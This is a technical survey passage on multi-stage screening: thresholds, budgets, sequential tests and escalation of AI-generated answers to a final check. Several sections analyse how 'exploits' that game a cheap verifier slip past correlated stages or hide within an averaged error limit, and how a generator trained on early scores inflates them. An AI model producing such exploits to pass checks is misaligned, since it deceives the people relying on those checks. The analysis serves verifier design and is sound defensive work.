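| Design | Second tests per 1,000 candidates | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|
| First test only | 0 | 0.9255 |
| Top 10% to the second test, first score discarded | 100 | 0.922 |
| Top 20% to the second test, first score discarded | 200 | 0.931 |
| Second test only, on everyone | 1,000 | 0.933 |
| Top 10% to the second test, ranked on both scores | 100 | 0.936 |
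| Top 10% to an exact second test | 100 | 0.956 |
| Perfect selection | | 0.975 |

Keeping the first score helps more than doubling the number of second tests, and it costs nothing. Sending more candidates to the second stage also reverses the loss, because the better test then makes more of the rejections. How many to send depends on prices, and a team can find the number by optimizing all its thresholds together.

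An exact second test reverses the result by a wide margin. The second score then gives the true value, so the first score is redundant. The remaining gap to 0.975 comes from good candidates that the first test rejected. If the engineer's reading is close to exact, it adds a great deal as a last stage. The case against adding a stage applies to intermediate tests that are only somewhat better than earlier ones.

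### Errors that the stages share

Lagziel and Lehrer assume that errors at different stages are independent, and the theorem on many stages depends entirely on this assumption. If the error is the same on every run, each candidate gets the same score ten times, so ten stages select exactly the candidates that one stage would. Their mean is then 0.9255, compared with 0.958 when errors are independent.

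For exploits the difference is larger. Suppose that each of two stages catches 90% of exploits. If their misses are independent, 10% of exploits get past the first stage and 10% of those get past the second, so 1% leak. If both stages have the same flaw, the second misses everything that the first missed, and 10% leak. In between, when the two kinds of miss have correlation $\phi$, the leak is

$$0.01 + 0.09\,\phi.$$

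A correlation of 0.3 gives 3.7%, nearly four times the figure that a team would get by multiplying the two miss rates.

The gain from the hour-long test is just as sensitive to the share of bad programs it passes. The figure of 77% good programs is based on the test passing 5% of the bad programs that passed the first test. If it passes half of them, perhaps because both tests rely on the same faulty validity check, only 25% of the programs that pass both tests are good, and the engineer finds five good programs among the 20 instead of 15.

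The relevant measure is therefore how often the second stage misses exploits that the first has already missed. Its miss rate on exploits in general is a poor guide to this. The relevant rate is hard to measure because such exploits are scarce. If a team has 100 known exploits and the first stage catches 90, only ten remain for testing the second. Even if the second stage catches all ten, its true miss rate on such exploits could easily be 20%.

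Adding more judges who share an error runs into a hard limit. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the arithmetic for people comparing the answers of two AI models. If any two judgments have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ of them carry as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, which never exceeds $1/\rho$. One comparison that needs 1,051 independent judgments needs 1,174 at a correlation of 0.0001. At 0.001 no number is enough, since the limit is 1,000. The same limit applies to repeated tests of a single candidate.

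Lee found almost no sign of correlation within prompts on Chatbot Arena, a site where people enter their own prompts and vote between two models' answers. But for any pair of models, nearly every prompt appeared only once, so Lee could hardly have detected any such correlation.

### Screening for where to spend human judgments

Lee also studied a screening stage that selects prompts instead of candidates, to find out whether people prefer one model to another. If the better model wins a share $0.5+\delta$ of the judgments, detecting the difference 90% of the time at the 5% significance level takes about $2.63/\delta^2$ judgments. A margin $\delta$ of 0.10 requires 263 judgments, and a margin of 0.05 requires about 1,050. Of 34 pairs of models with at least 200 judgments each on Chatbot Arena, six had margins of 0.10 or less.

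Lee's two-stage design begins with a search for the types of prompts on which the models differ most. People give a small, equal number of judgments on each type. The procedure keeps the types with the largest estimated margins, typically 10% to 30% of them, and spends the rest of the budget there. The final test for a difference between the models uses the second-stage judgments.

A worked example shows when this helps. It has 20 equally common types of prompt, a budget of 1,000 judgments and an overall margin of 0.04. Spreading the judgments evenly across the types detects the difference about 72% of the time. The two-stage design first spends 30 judgments on each type, about the minimum Lee recommends, which leaves 400 for the four types it keeps.

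If the whole difference comes from four types with a margin of 0.20 each, the final test detects it about 98% of the time, even when the screening finds only two of the four. If every type has the same margin of 0.04, the screening has no larger-margin types to find but still uses up 600 judgments, and the detection rate falls to 36%.

In Lee's simulations, too, screening raised the detection rate when a few types held most of the signal and lowered it when the signal was diffuse. Screening often missed the exact set of best types, but the types it chose still held a disproportionate share of the signal. The paper also proves that, in the worst case, no allocation of judgments improves on an even spread by more than a constant factor.

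The evidence from real judgments is weaker. Lee replayed both designs by drawing repeatedly from judgments that people had already made. On MT-Bench, a benchmark with a fixed set of prompts, screening raised the average detection rate across 15 pairs of models from 6.7% to 8.1%. The largest gain was 17.5 percentage points, and most pairs gained nothing. Neither design detected much, since a test at the 5% level reports a difference up to 5% of the time when none exists. Lee still considers even small gains meaningful when detection is so unlikely. On Chatbot Arena, where the replay had to group prompts into broad types such as languages, screening brought no average gain and sometimes did harm.

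A team may not be able to tell from a small pilot whether its signal is concentrated. Lee calls the signal concentrated if the top types hold at least 1.5 or 2 times their proportional share of the total squared margin, calculated from estimated margins. With 30 judgments per type, random error alone produces estimated margins of around 0.09 in either direction. If the models did not differ at all, the top 20% of types would still hold about 65% of the total, more than three times their share. The team would wrongly conclude that the signal was concentrated and waste its budget on screening.

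## Setting stage thresholds under a fixed budget in molecular screening

When all stages share a fixed budget, their thresholds need to be chosen together, because a lenient early threshold sends more candidates to the next test and leaves less of the budget for later ones. In *Optimal Decision Making in High-Throughput Virtual Screening Pipelines*, Woo and colleagues (2021) treat the choice of all the thresholds as one optimization problem. Like the docking studies, they consider virtual screening, but they use a series of computer models, each more accurate than the last and requiring more computation.

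### Thresholds as one optimization problem

Let $N$ be the number of molecules and $n$ the number of stages. Stage $i$ costs $c_i$ per molecule, gives each molecule a score $y_i$, and passes those with a score of at least $\lambda_i$. The last threshold, $\lambda_n$, is fixed in advance because it defines which molecules the chemists want. If they could lower it, they could raise the yield by accepting worse molecules.

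Suppose the joint distribution of the scores is known, meaning how often each combination of scores occurs. The expected number of molecules that pass every stage is then

$$N\,P(y_1\ge\lambda_1,\;\dots,\;y_n\ge\lambda_n).$$

The method chooses $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_{n-1}$ to make this as large as possible within a budget $C$:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,N\,P(y_1\ge\lambda_1,\;\dots,\;y_{i-1}\ge\lambda_{i-1})\;\le\;C.$$

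Each term is the amount of budget a stage uses per molecule times the number of molecules that reach it. Every molecule reaches the first stage, so the probability of reaching it is 1.

The joint distribution has to come from training molecules that have been through every stage. Woo and colleagues fit a Gaussian mixture to their scores, which describes the data as several overlapping bell-shaped clouds. The fitting procedure, expectation-maximization, first calculates how likely each molecule is to belong to each cloud, then re-estimates the size, centre and shape of every cloud using those probabilities as weights. It repeats both steps until the fit stops improving.

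Producing the training data can use more resources than the screen itself. If the four stages use 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units per molecule, scoring one molecule at every stage uses 1,111 units, and scoring a thousand uses over a million. If one molecule in a thousand is good enough, a random training set of a thousand will contain about one. The yield estimate therefore relies on the assumed bell shapes, because there are almost no data in the part of the distribution that determines the yield. The method makes most sense when the training scores already exist or the same pipeline will run many times.

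Reyes, Liu and Díaz Vargas (2022), in *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty for Multi-stage Pipelines*, start from an assumed distribution instead. They draw simulated scores from it, run the pipeline on them under each possible allocation of tests, and pick the allocation with the best average result. They measure the result by the best final score among the survivors, not the number above a threshold. They argue that testing fewer candidates than the budget allows is never optimal, so only allocations that use the full budget need simulating. This is true at the last stage, because one more check cannot lower the best score found. At an earlier stage, it requires the test to be informative. If a middle test tends to score bad molecules higher, giving it more candidates makes the finalists worse.

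### A two-stage budget by hand

Suppose a library has 100,000 molecules, the first test costs 1 per molecule, the final check costs 1,000 per molecule, and the total budget is 300,000. Testing every molecule once leaves 200,000, enough for final checks on 200 molecules. The first threshold therefore has to pass the top 0.2% of the library. If the scores are normally distributed, the threshold is 2.88 standard deviations above the mean.

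A molecule counts as a hit if its final score is in the top 0.1%, so the library holds 100 hits. Suppose the two scores are jointly normal with correlation 0.7. The 200 finalists will then include about 24 hits. Without the first test, the team could afford 300 final checks on molecules picked at random, and should expect to find 0.3 hits. Running the first test on only half the library would free money for 50 more finalists, but the number of hits found would fall to about 19, because half the hits in the library would never be tested.

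A first test with no correlation would leave the team with 0.2 hits, fewer than the 0.3 it could get by skipping the test. A negative correlation would leave it with fewer than 0.2. Reyes and colleagues likewise found in simulations that screening can do worse than random selection, depending on how the scores at different stages are related.

A better but more expensive first test, at 2 per compound, would cost 200,000 for the whole library and leave enough of the budget for only 100 finalists.

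| First test | Molecules tested | Finalists | Hits found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 300 | 0.3 |
| Costs 1, correlation 0.7 | 100,000 | 200 | 24 |
| Costs 2, correlation 0.8 | 100,000 | 100 | 26 |
| Costs 2, correlation 0.9 | 100,000 | 100 | 44 |
| Costs 10, correlation 0.9 | 22,000 | 80 | 17 |

Doubling the price halves the number of finalists, and the better test is worth the extra money only if its correlation is above about 0.78. At a price of 10, the team can no longer test every molecule. Its best option is to test about 22,000, which leaves out most of the hits. The first tests in the last two rows are equally accurate, so the entire difference between 44 and 17 hits comes from the price.

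### The same test as a middle stage

The middle test, which costs 10, does badly as a replacement for the cheap test but is very useful after it. Suppose the team runs the cheap test on all 100,000 molecules, the middle test on the best of them, and the final check on the best of those. One final check costs as much as 100 middle tests. The results below assume that the errors of the two cheaper tests are unrelated.

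| Middle tests | Final checks | Hits found |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 24 |
| 2,000 | 180 | 54 |
| 4,000 | 160 | 55 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 45 |
| 15,000 | 50 | 29 |

With 4,000 middle tests, the team finds more than twice as many hits for the same money. It gives up 40 final checks, but the remaining 160 go to much better molecules. If more than 4,000 molecules pass the first cut, fewer hits are lost there, but the team can no longer afford to check the ones it has kept. A team that sets each threshold separately would miss this trade-off. Looking only at the first cut, it would pass 10,000 molecules, because that keeps 93 of the 100 hits, while passing 4,000 keeps about 79.

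Anything from 2,000 to 5,000 middle tests gives nearly the maximum yield, so a simpler rule can do well by luck. Passing 4% of the molecules at each of the two cuts happens to cost exactly 300,000 and gives the best row in the table. Passing 2% costs only 160,000 and finds 25 hits, while passing 5% costs 400,000. If the cheap test's correlation were 0.5 instead of 0.7, the best number of middle tests would rise to between 6,000 and 8,000, but the 4% rule would still find 39 hits, against 42 for the optimum.

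Woo and colleagues simulated four stages with costs of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 per molecule, and varied the correlation between stages. They also paired the last stage with each of the cheaper ones in turn, the same comparison of first tests made above. They applied the method to a pipeline for identifying long non-coding RNAs, molecules that cells copy from DNA but do not use as instructions for making proteins. Their baselines passed a fixed fraction at each stage, and one of those fractions came close to the optimum, which is consistent with the broad maximum in the example. Joint optimization is still useful because it finds a good fraction without trial and error and shows in advance what a given budget can achieve.

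Real screens do not always benefit from more stages. *Beyond the Score* compared 20 ways of combining three methods (docking, similarity to known active compounds, and a trained classifier), with every strategy selecting the same number of compounds. The sequential funnels recovered no more active compounds than the classifier alone, on average across five target proteins. The classifier was also the most accurate single method for all five, so a later stage could easily discard active compounds it had correctly selected. Comparing shortlists of equal size shows which strategy picks better compounds, but it does not account for the computing time a funnel saves, which is the usual reason for building one.

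### Thresholds that share an error limit

The same coupling appears when the aim is to minimize cost at a fixed accuracy. *CascadeFilter* (He, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that use language models to find documents that match a description, such as reviews that mention a billing problem. A small model first reads a short extract. If its confidence score is below a first threshold, it reads the full document. If the new score is below a second threshold, a large model decides. Unlike a molecular screen, this system accepts the small model's answer when its confidence score meets the threshold.

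In their illustration, the three steps cost 1, 3 and 20. A document that scores 0.85 on the extract and 0.90 on the full text costs 1 if the first threshold is 0.80, 4 if the two thresholds are 0.90 and 0.85, and 24 if they are 0.90 and 0.95. The second threshold affects only documents that score below the first, so its effect on total cost cannot be calculated independently of the first.

Raising either threshold never lowers the cost. With the first threshold fixed, raising the second never increases disagreement with the large model, because it only sends that model more documents. The lowest second threshold that meets the error limit is therefore the cheapest acceptable one. Raising the first threshold, however, can increase errors, because the small model sometimes gets an answer right from the extract and wrong from the full text. He and colleagues therefore try many first thresholds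 and look for the best second threshold for each.

To avoid picking a pair that looks accurate only by chance, they also fix the list of pairs in advance, have the large model label a random sample of the documents, and test the pairs against those labels, correcting for the number of tests. The method then uses the cheapest pair that passes, or the large model for everything if none does. The guarantee covers agreement with the large model, which can be wrong.

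### Successive halving

A team without training scores can use successive halving, which needs no joint distribution. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Jamieson and Talwalkar, 2015) applies it to choosing training settings for a machine-learning model. The algorithm divides the budget equally among the rounds. In each round, it trains all surviving candidates for the same number of further steps, measures their losses, and drops the worse half.

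A budget of 102,400 training steps for 1,024 candidates allows ten rounds of 10,240 steps. Every candidate gets 10 steps in the first round, and the two that reach the last round get 5,120 more each. The winner gets 10,230 steps in total, compared with the 100 each candidate would get if the budget were divided evenly.

The algorithm comes with a guarantee. Let $\nu_i$ be the final loss of the $i$-th best candidate, and let $\bar\gamma(t)$ be the largest gap that can remain between any candidate's loss after $t$ steps and its final loss. Two candidates are certain to be in the right order once this gap is less than half the difference between their final losses. Write $\bar\gamma^{-1}(a)$ for the number of steps it takes the gap to fall to $a$. The algorithm returns the best of $n$ candidates if the budget exceeds

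$$2\lceil\log_2 n\rceil\,\max_{i\ge 2}\; i\left(1+\bar\gamma^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\nu_i-\nu_1}{2}\right)\right).$$

The algorithm can run without knowledge of $\bar\gamma$, and a small budget is enough if the losses settle quickly. But confirming that the winner is the best requires knowing $\bar\gamma$. In experiments, Jamieson and Talwalkar typically reached accuracy comparable to standard baselines about ten times faster.

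Finding the single best candidate takes many measurements when several others are nearly as good. *Hyperband* (2016), which builds on successive halving, gives a bound on the budget for the easier goal of finding a candidate in the top share $q$. For noisy measurements, the main terms of the bound grow with the inverse square of the gap between the best candidate and those outside the top share. If that gap is ten times the gap between the best and the second best, the largest of those terms is 100 times smaller than it would be for finding the single best.

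Molecular screening violates successive halving's assumption that a candidate's score approaches its final value as more budget is spent on it. A partly trained model's loss does this as training continues, but running a docking program for longer does not make its score converge to the laboratory result. When each stage is a different test, an early stage can reject the best molecule no matter how much money the team spends on that stage.

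Spending equally on each stage is still a simple starting point. In the three-stage example, this means 100,000 per stage, which covers 10,000 middle tests and 100 final checks. These find 45 hits, ten fewer than the optimum but almost twice as many as without the middle test. The fraction of molecules passed has to depend on the test prices. Passing half the library after the first test would require 50,000 middle tests, which would cost 500,000, well over the whole budget. With the four-stage prices used by Woo and colleagues, equal spending means passing a tenth of the molecules each time.

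### Pricing the mistakes

All of the screening examples assume a fixed budget. Woo and colleagues also offer an objective without a budget limit, which minimizes a weighted combination of missed yield and cost. Choosing the weight means deciding how much a hit is worth.

Suppose a hit is worth 50,000. In the two-stage example, the lowest-scoring of the 200 finalists still has a 6.6% chance of being a hit. Checking it costs 1,000 and brings in 3,300 on average, so the team should spend more and lower the threshold until that chance falls to the break-even level of 2%. This would give about 1,000 finalists, including about 52 hits, at a total cost of 1.1 million. The new threshold, 2.32 standard deviations above the mean, doesn't depend on the size of the library, whereas under a fixed budget the threshold has to rise as the library grows.

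If a hit is worth only 5,000, the same rule leaves 19 finalists, about five of them hits. Those hits would be worth less than the 100,000 spent on the first test, so the team should not run the screen, a conclusion it would have missed if it had treated the budget as fixed.

*Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection* (Chick, Li and Hong, 2026) develops this approach for choosing the best of several options from noisy measurements. It minimizes the expected cost of measuring plus the expected loss from picking the wrong option, with both in the same units. Most other methods minimize either the expected loss within a fixed budget or the number of measurements needed for a fixed precision, such as a 95% chance of picking the best.

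Their main example compares one option of unknown value with an alternative worth exactly zero. Each measurement has a standard deviation of 100,000, and prior knowledge is equivalent to five measurements. If each measurement costs 1, the best fixed number of measurements is 207. The expected total cost is then 418.6, about half from measurement and half from wrong choices. If each measurement costs 1/8, the best number rises to 594 and the expected total cost falls to 148.9.

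With 207 measurements, the procedure picks the wrong option 39% of the time when the true difference is 2,000. That error rate exceeds a fixed 5% limit, but the average loss is only about 770. Meeting the 5% limit at that difference would be worth the money only if a measurement cost less than about 1/1,030.

Deciding after each measurement whether to continue lowers the total cost further, to about 190 in the same example. This takes 119 measurements on average, but the number varies widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 164, so a team with a hard limit on final checks could not always follow the rule.

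Chick and colleagues also propose a sequential rule for several options that does not need a prior distribution. It estimates how much one more measurement of each option would reduce the expected loss, measures the option with the largest gain net of cost, and stops when no gain exceeds its cost. Because the rule accounts for only the next measurement, it can stop too early, especially when measurements are cheap. In their simulations with five options, no procedure had the lowest total cost in every case. Fixed budgets did well when they happened to suit the problem, and fixed-precision methods did worst relative to the others when measurements were expensive.

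### When the generator learns the test

A joint distribution estimated from past molecules can become outdated once a generative model trains on the first-stage scores, as can the one-second test's false acceptance rate. Suppose every first-stage score rises by one standard deviation while the final scores stay the same. About 3,000 molecules would then pass the old threshold instead of 200, and checking them all would require a budget of 3 million instead of 200,000.

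Selecting the top 200 molecules by rank stays within the budget, but the yield can still fall. If the scores have risen unevenly and the correlation has fallen from 0.7 to 0.4, those 200 molecules include about five hits instead of 24. If exploits fill the top of the ranking, there may be no hits. The optimizer would still predict 24 because it calculates the yield from the old distribution.

The simpler rules have the same problem. Successive halving needs no estimated distribution, but its guarantee assumes that the algorithm's earlier choices do not affect the losses. A search that generates new candidates from the survivors violates that assumption. The guarantee in *CascadeFilter* is also limited, because it covers only the collection that the calibration sample came from, so a new collection needs a new sample.

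A team could give the final check to a random sample of each new batch, including molecules that the first test would reject. With a sample of 50, the standard error of a correlation of 0.7 is about 0.07, small enough to notice a fall to 0.4. Checking 50 molecules costs 50,000, a quarter of the money for final checks in the two-stage example. The team could then recompute its thresholds for each batch, or update them as results arrive. But a random sample of 50 will rarely include a molecule near the threshold, so a flaw that affects only the highest scores would probably go unnoticed. To find such a flaw, the team has to compare the number of hits among the finalists with the number the model predicted.

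## Accepting, rejecting or escalating one answer at a time

A system that answers questions as they arrive has to deal with each answer before it sees the next, so it can't rank all its answers before sending any to the final check, as a team screening a pool of candidates can. After the preliminary check, it can accept the answer, reject it, or escalate it to the final check. Such rules derive from the sequential probability ratio test, which Wald (1945) introduced in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. That test also has a middle region, where the evidence is not yet strong enough to decide either way.

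### Wald's test

Suppose a team can run a quick test on the same program as often as it likes, and the test's errors are independent between runs. A good program passes each run with probability 2/3, and a bad one with probability 1/3. After each run, the team calculates the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far if the program is good, divided by their probability if it is bad. The ratio starts at 1, doubles with each pass and halves with each failure.

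The team accepts the program once the ratio reaches an upper bound, rejects it once the ratio falls to a lower bound, and otherwise runs the test again. If the team will tolerate a false acceptance rate $\alpha$ and a false rejection rate $\beta$, the upper and lower bounds are

$$\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}.$$

For 5% false acceptance and 10% false rejection, the upper bound is 18 and the lower bound is about 0.105. The upper bound limits false acceptance because a good program is at least 18 times as likely as a bad one to produce any series of results that ends in acceptance. So if 90% of good programs are accepted, at most 5% of bad ones are.

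In the example, the team accepts when passes outnumber failures by five and rejects when failures outnumber passes by four. The actual error rates are 2.9% and 6.1%, lower than the targets because the ratio moves in jumps and overshoots the bounds. Reaching a decision takes 13 runs on average for a good program and 11 for a bad one. If the team fixed the number of runs in advance, it would need 26 to get both error rates this low. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential analysis*, Wald showed that no rule with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, whether the candidate is good or bad.

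All this depends on fresh errors. An exploit that passes every run reaches the upper bound after five.

The bounds also don't depend on how common good programs are. In the running example, a single pass on the one-second test gives a likelihood ratio of 18 (90% divided by 5%), which is enough to accept the program, but only about 15% of the programs that pass are good. To be 90% sure that a program is good, the team would need a ratio of 891.

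A second version of the test accounts for how rare good candidates are by using their share of all candidates as the starting probability that a candidate is good. It also assigns a penalty to each observation and each kind of mistake. According to Encyclopedia of Mathematics, the best rule is then to keep testing while the probability that the candidate is good lies between two fixed numbers.

### Stopping an agent that is going to fail

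*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) applies a one-sided version of the idea to AI agents, which carry out a task through a series of actions. A verifier model scores the work after each action. The aim is to stop runs that will fail while stopping few that would succeed.

Their ratio is how likely the scores so far are in failed runs, divided by how likely they are in successful runs. If the team knew this ratio exactly, it could stop every run whose ratio passed 20 and wrongly stop at most 5% of successful runs. This limit would hold however long the runs lasted, even if successive scores were not independent. In practice, the method estimates the ratio from past runs with known outcomes, then sets the stopping threshold using the highest values the ratio reached in a separate set of successful runs.

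A simpler rule stops a run when the verifier's estimate of its chance of success falls below a limit. With a limit of 40% on the HotpotQA question set, this rule caught 84% of the failing runs but also stopped 60% of the runs that would have succeeded. *E-valuator* caught 78% of the failing runs and stopped 31% of the successful ones. Recalibrating the verifier's scores did not reliably fix the simpler rule, because the false alarm rate depends on how many successful runs ever get a low score, and calibration only makes each score match how often runs with that score succeed.

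The savings can be modest. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the method kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens. Skipping 16% of the problems at random would have kept about 84% of the accuracy.

### The price of a final check

*When to Trust the Cheap Check*, by Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), covers when to accept, reject or escalate an answer. The cheap check gives each answer one score $W$ between 0 and 1. The final check determines whether the answer is right, and the paper treats its result as correct by definition.

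The theory begins with a calibrated cheap check, meaning that among answers with a score of 0.8, 80% are right. Accepting an answer unchecked is then a mistake with probability $1-W$, and rejecting it is a mistake with probability $W$. If a false acceptance costs $a$, a false rejection costs $b$ and a final check costs 1, the expected costs are

$$\text{accept: } a(1-W),\qquad \text{reject: } bW,\qquad \text{check: } 1.$$

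The best policy takes the action with the lowest expected loss at each score. As the score rises, the expected loss from accepting falls and the expected loss from rejecting rises, while the loss from checking stays the same. Checking can therefore be the best action only in a single interval in the middle. By the paper's two-threshold theorem, if $1/b < 1-1/a$, the policy rejects below $1/b$, accepts above $1-1/a$, and checks everything between.

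Suppose the loss is $a=10$ for accepting a wrong answer, $b=4$ for rejecting a correct one and 1 for checking. For an answer with a score of 0.60, the expected loss is 4 if the system accepts it and 2.4 if it rejects it, so it should check the answer. At 0.95, the expected loss from accepting is only 0.5, so the system should accept. It should reject answers that score below 0.25, accept those above 0.90 and check the rest.

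If a check costs 2 instead of 1, the system should reject below 0.50 and accept above 0.80. The two thresholds meet at 0.71 when a check costs about 2.86, and above that cost the system should check nothing. The table shows the effect on 1,000 answers, assuming every score is equally common.

| Price of a check | Reject below | Accept above | Final checks | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
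|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 650 | 5 | 31 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 300 | 20 | 125 |
| Over 2.86 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 41 | 255 |

Every row uses the same generator and the same cheap check, and shows the best policy at its price for a final check. As final checks become more expensive, the number of mistakes rises from 36 to 296.

A fixed limit on the number of checks has the same effect as a price per check. A team that can check only 300 of the 1,000 answers does best with the thresholds in the second row, whatever it pays its reviewers. If 2,000 answers arrive and the team can still check only 300, the best thresholds move to 0.61 and 0.76. The team then accepts 59 wrong answers instead of 20 and rejects 369 right ones instead of 125, so the number of mistakes nearly triples when the number of answers doubles.

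### Calibration and sharpness

A calibrated score can still be useless. If half of all answers are right, a cheap check that gives every answer 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but at a price of 1 the system would have to send everything to the final check. Kiyani and colleagues call the missing property sharpness, meaning that scores are often close to 0 or 1. The lowest achievable expected cost per answer is

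$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\{1,\;a(1-W),\;bW\}\right].$$

With the costs above, this is 1 for the check that always gives 0.5 and 0.825 for the evenly spread scores in the table. It is 0.14 for a calibrated check that gives half the answers 0.02 and the other half 0.98, and the system then needs no final checks.

The paper measures sharpness as the average distance of the score from 0.5, so its maximum is 0.5. The preliminary check averaged 0.467 on level 2 MATH problems, which are among the easier ones, and 0.358 on the hardest level. This measure counts confident scores whether or not they are justified, so an exploit that scores 0.99 makes the check look sharper.

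On the paper's level 2 problems, the cheap check's scores ranked answers well but estimated the probability of correctness worse than a constant would have. A right answer outscored a wrong one 88% of the time, but the scores had a mean squared error of 0.089. The generator got 92.2% of the problems right, so giving every answer a score of 0.922 would have reduced the error to 0.072. A team could use such scores, but it could not take its thresholds directly from the cost formula.

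### Learning the thresholds from the checks

The practical algorithm, Selective Strong Verification, therefore does not assume calibration. The team sets a limit $\alpha$ on the share of wrong answers that the system accepts unchecked and a limit $\beta$ on the share of right answers that it rejects unchecked. The algorithm starts with a guess for each threshold and adjusts it as the results of final checks come in.

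It sends every answer between the thresholds to the final check. It also checks a small random share of the answers above the accept threshold and below the reject threshold, and follows the result. Whenever a check shows that an answer was wrong, the accept threshold $\tau_A$ changes by

$$\eta\;\frac{\mathbf{1}\{W>\tau_A\}-\alpha}{q}.$$

Here $\eta$ is a step size, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{W>\tau_A\}$ is 1 if the answer scored above the threshold and 0 otherwise. The algorithm checks an answer in that region with probability $q$, so $q$ is 1 between the thresholds. The reject threshold follows a mirror-image rule that uses right answers, and a further rule keeps the two thresholds from crossing.

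Suppose $\eta$ is 0.01, $\alpha$ is 5%, and the algorithm checks 10% of confident decisions. If a random check finds a wrong answer above the accept threshold, that threshold rises by 0.095. If a check finds a wrong answer between the thresholds, the accept threshold falls by 0.0005. These rises and falls balance when 5% of wrong answers score above the accept threshold.

Dividing by $q$ is called importance weighting. The algorithm detects only about a tenth of the wrong answers above the threshold, so each one it detects has to count ten times.

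Without the random checks, the algorithm would detect wrong answers only between the thresholds, and each of those lowers the accept threshold. For the same reason, the reject threshold could only rise. The two would move toward each other until the system checked almost nothing, and no evidence would move them apart. In this algorithm, the random checks only adjust thresholds and correct individual answers, whereas in reinforcement learning they can also change what the model learns to produce.

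However, they use up capacity. If 80% of answers fall in the two confident regions and the system checks a tenth of those, it uses final checks on 8% of all answers, which it would otherwise have accepted or rejected without one.

### How strong the guarantee is

Kiyani and colleagues prove that after $N$ wrong answers, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the share accepted unchecked is at most $\alpha$ plus

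$$\frac{1+2\eta/q_{\min}}{\eta N}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{N q_{\min}}}+\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{3Nq_{\min}},$$

where $q_{\min}$ is the smallest probability of a random check. The same bound holds for right answers rejected, with $\beta$ in place of $\alpha$ and $N$ counting right answers.

The first term reflects the time the threshold takes to settle. The other two arise because checks reveal only a sample of the algorithm's confident mistakes. They depend on $N$ and $q_{\min}$ only through their product, so a team that checks a tenth as often needs ten times as many answers to make them as small. The next table gives the guaranteed limit for a target of 5%, with $\eta$ = 0.05 and 95% confidence.

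| Wrong answers so far | Checking 10% of confident decisions | Checking 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | no guarantee |
| 10,000 | 15% | 38% |
| 100,000 | 8% | 15% |

A small team would wait a long time for a useful guarantee. In the paper's experiments, however, error rates were much closer to the target than the guarantee requires. With both limits at 5%, the final rates were between 4.3% and 5.4%. But Kiyani and colleagues used different step sizes and starting thresholds for different problem sets and limits, and a team that cannot see its true error rates would find it harder to choose them well.

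The bound is loose, but it assumes nothing about where the answers come from. It holds even if the questions get harder or the generator responds to earlier decisions, as long as the random checks remain unpredictable. The thresholds fitted to past molecules in the previous section lack this protection.

### Results on mathematics and Sudoku

In the MATH experiments, GPT-4o-mini wrote solutions one after another until the system accepted one or ran out of attempts. DeepSeek-Chat gave each answer a preliminary score, and GPT-4o did the final checks by comparing answers with the answer key. On the hardest problems, the system reached 60% accuracy with two final checks per problem, compared with 63.5% and 2.8 checks when it checked every answer. On easier problems, where the preliminary scores were sharper, it came close to the accuracy of checking every answer with a smaller fraction of the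 checks.

The Sudoku experiment applied the method to single steps. GPT-4o-mini filled in a 4×4 grid one digit at a time, and a program compared each escalated digit with the solution. One wrong digit often makes the puzzle unsolvable.

| Policy | Puzzles solved | Final checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Check every digit | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Both error limits at 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Both at 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
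| Both at 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Both at 20% | 36.2% | 0.76 |
| Cheap check only | 33.6% | 0 |

With limits of 1%, the system solved 43.1% of the puzzles, compared with 44.2% under full checking, and used 46% fewer checks. The first two checks per puzzle, on average, raised the share solved by 8.5 percentage points, and the next three or so added 2.1. Even a perfect check on every digit left more than half the puzzles unsolved, because it can reject a wrong digit but not supply the right one.

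Both experiments used a final check that had access to the solution. A human reviewer of new work does not, so the results show how closely the algorithm can approach the reliability of its final check, whatever that reliability is.

### Exploits within the error limit

The guarantee covers an average over the whole stream. Suppose 10,000 wrong answers arrive and 200 of them are exploits that score 0.99. A 5% limit allows 500 false acceptances, so the system can accept every exploit that escapes a random check and still stay within the limit. If it randomly checks 10% of confident decisions, it accepts about 180 of the exploits.

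The random checks would catch the other 20 or so. The algorithm uses each one only to move a threshold, which drifts back down as checks find ordinary wrong answers with lower scores. A person who read those 20 failures might well notice that they shared a trick and could write a filter for it. Kiyani and colleagues list this averaging as a limitation, since their rule uses only the score, not the question or the answer. They suggest thresholds that depend on context as future work.

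If exploits instead made up more than 5% of wrong answers, the accept threshold would have to be above 0.99 much of the time, and the system would send nearly everything it used to accept to the final check. That would keep errors within the limit only if the extra checks were available. Selective Strong Verification holds the error rates fixed and lets the number of checks vary, but an engineer who can read 20 programs a day needs a rule that fixes the number of checks and reports how many errors result.

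Rare good candidates also cause the same difficulty here as with Wald's bounds. In the pool of 10,000 programs, a system that reached a 5% limit would accept mostly bad programs, even if it accepted every good one. For 90% of the accepted programs to be good, the limit would have to be about 0.11%. After 9,900 bad programs, with a tenth of confident decisions checked, the bound adds about 10 percentage points to that limit, which is about 90 times the limit itself. The method suits a stream of answers that are often right much better than a search for a few good programs in a large pool.

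### Choosing among several cheap checks

A single cheap check may suit some questions and not others. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) extends the method to several cheap checks that differ in price and strength, each with its own pair of thresholds. For every answer, the algorithm picks one check at random, giving a higher probability to those that have been cheap and have agreed with the final check.

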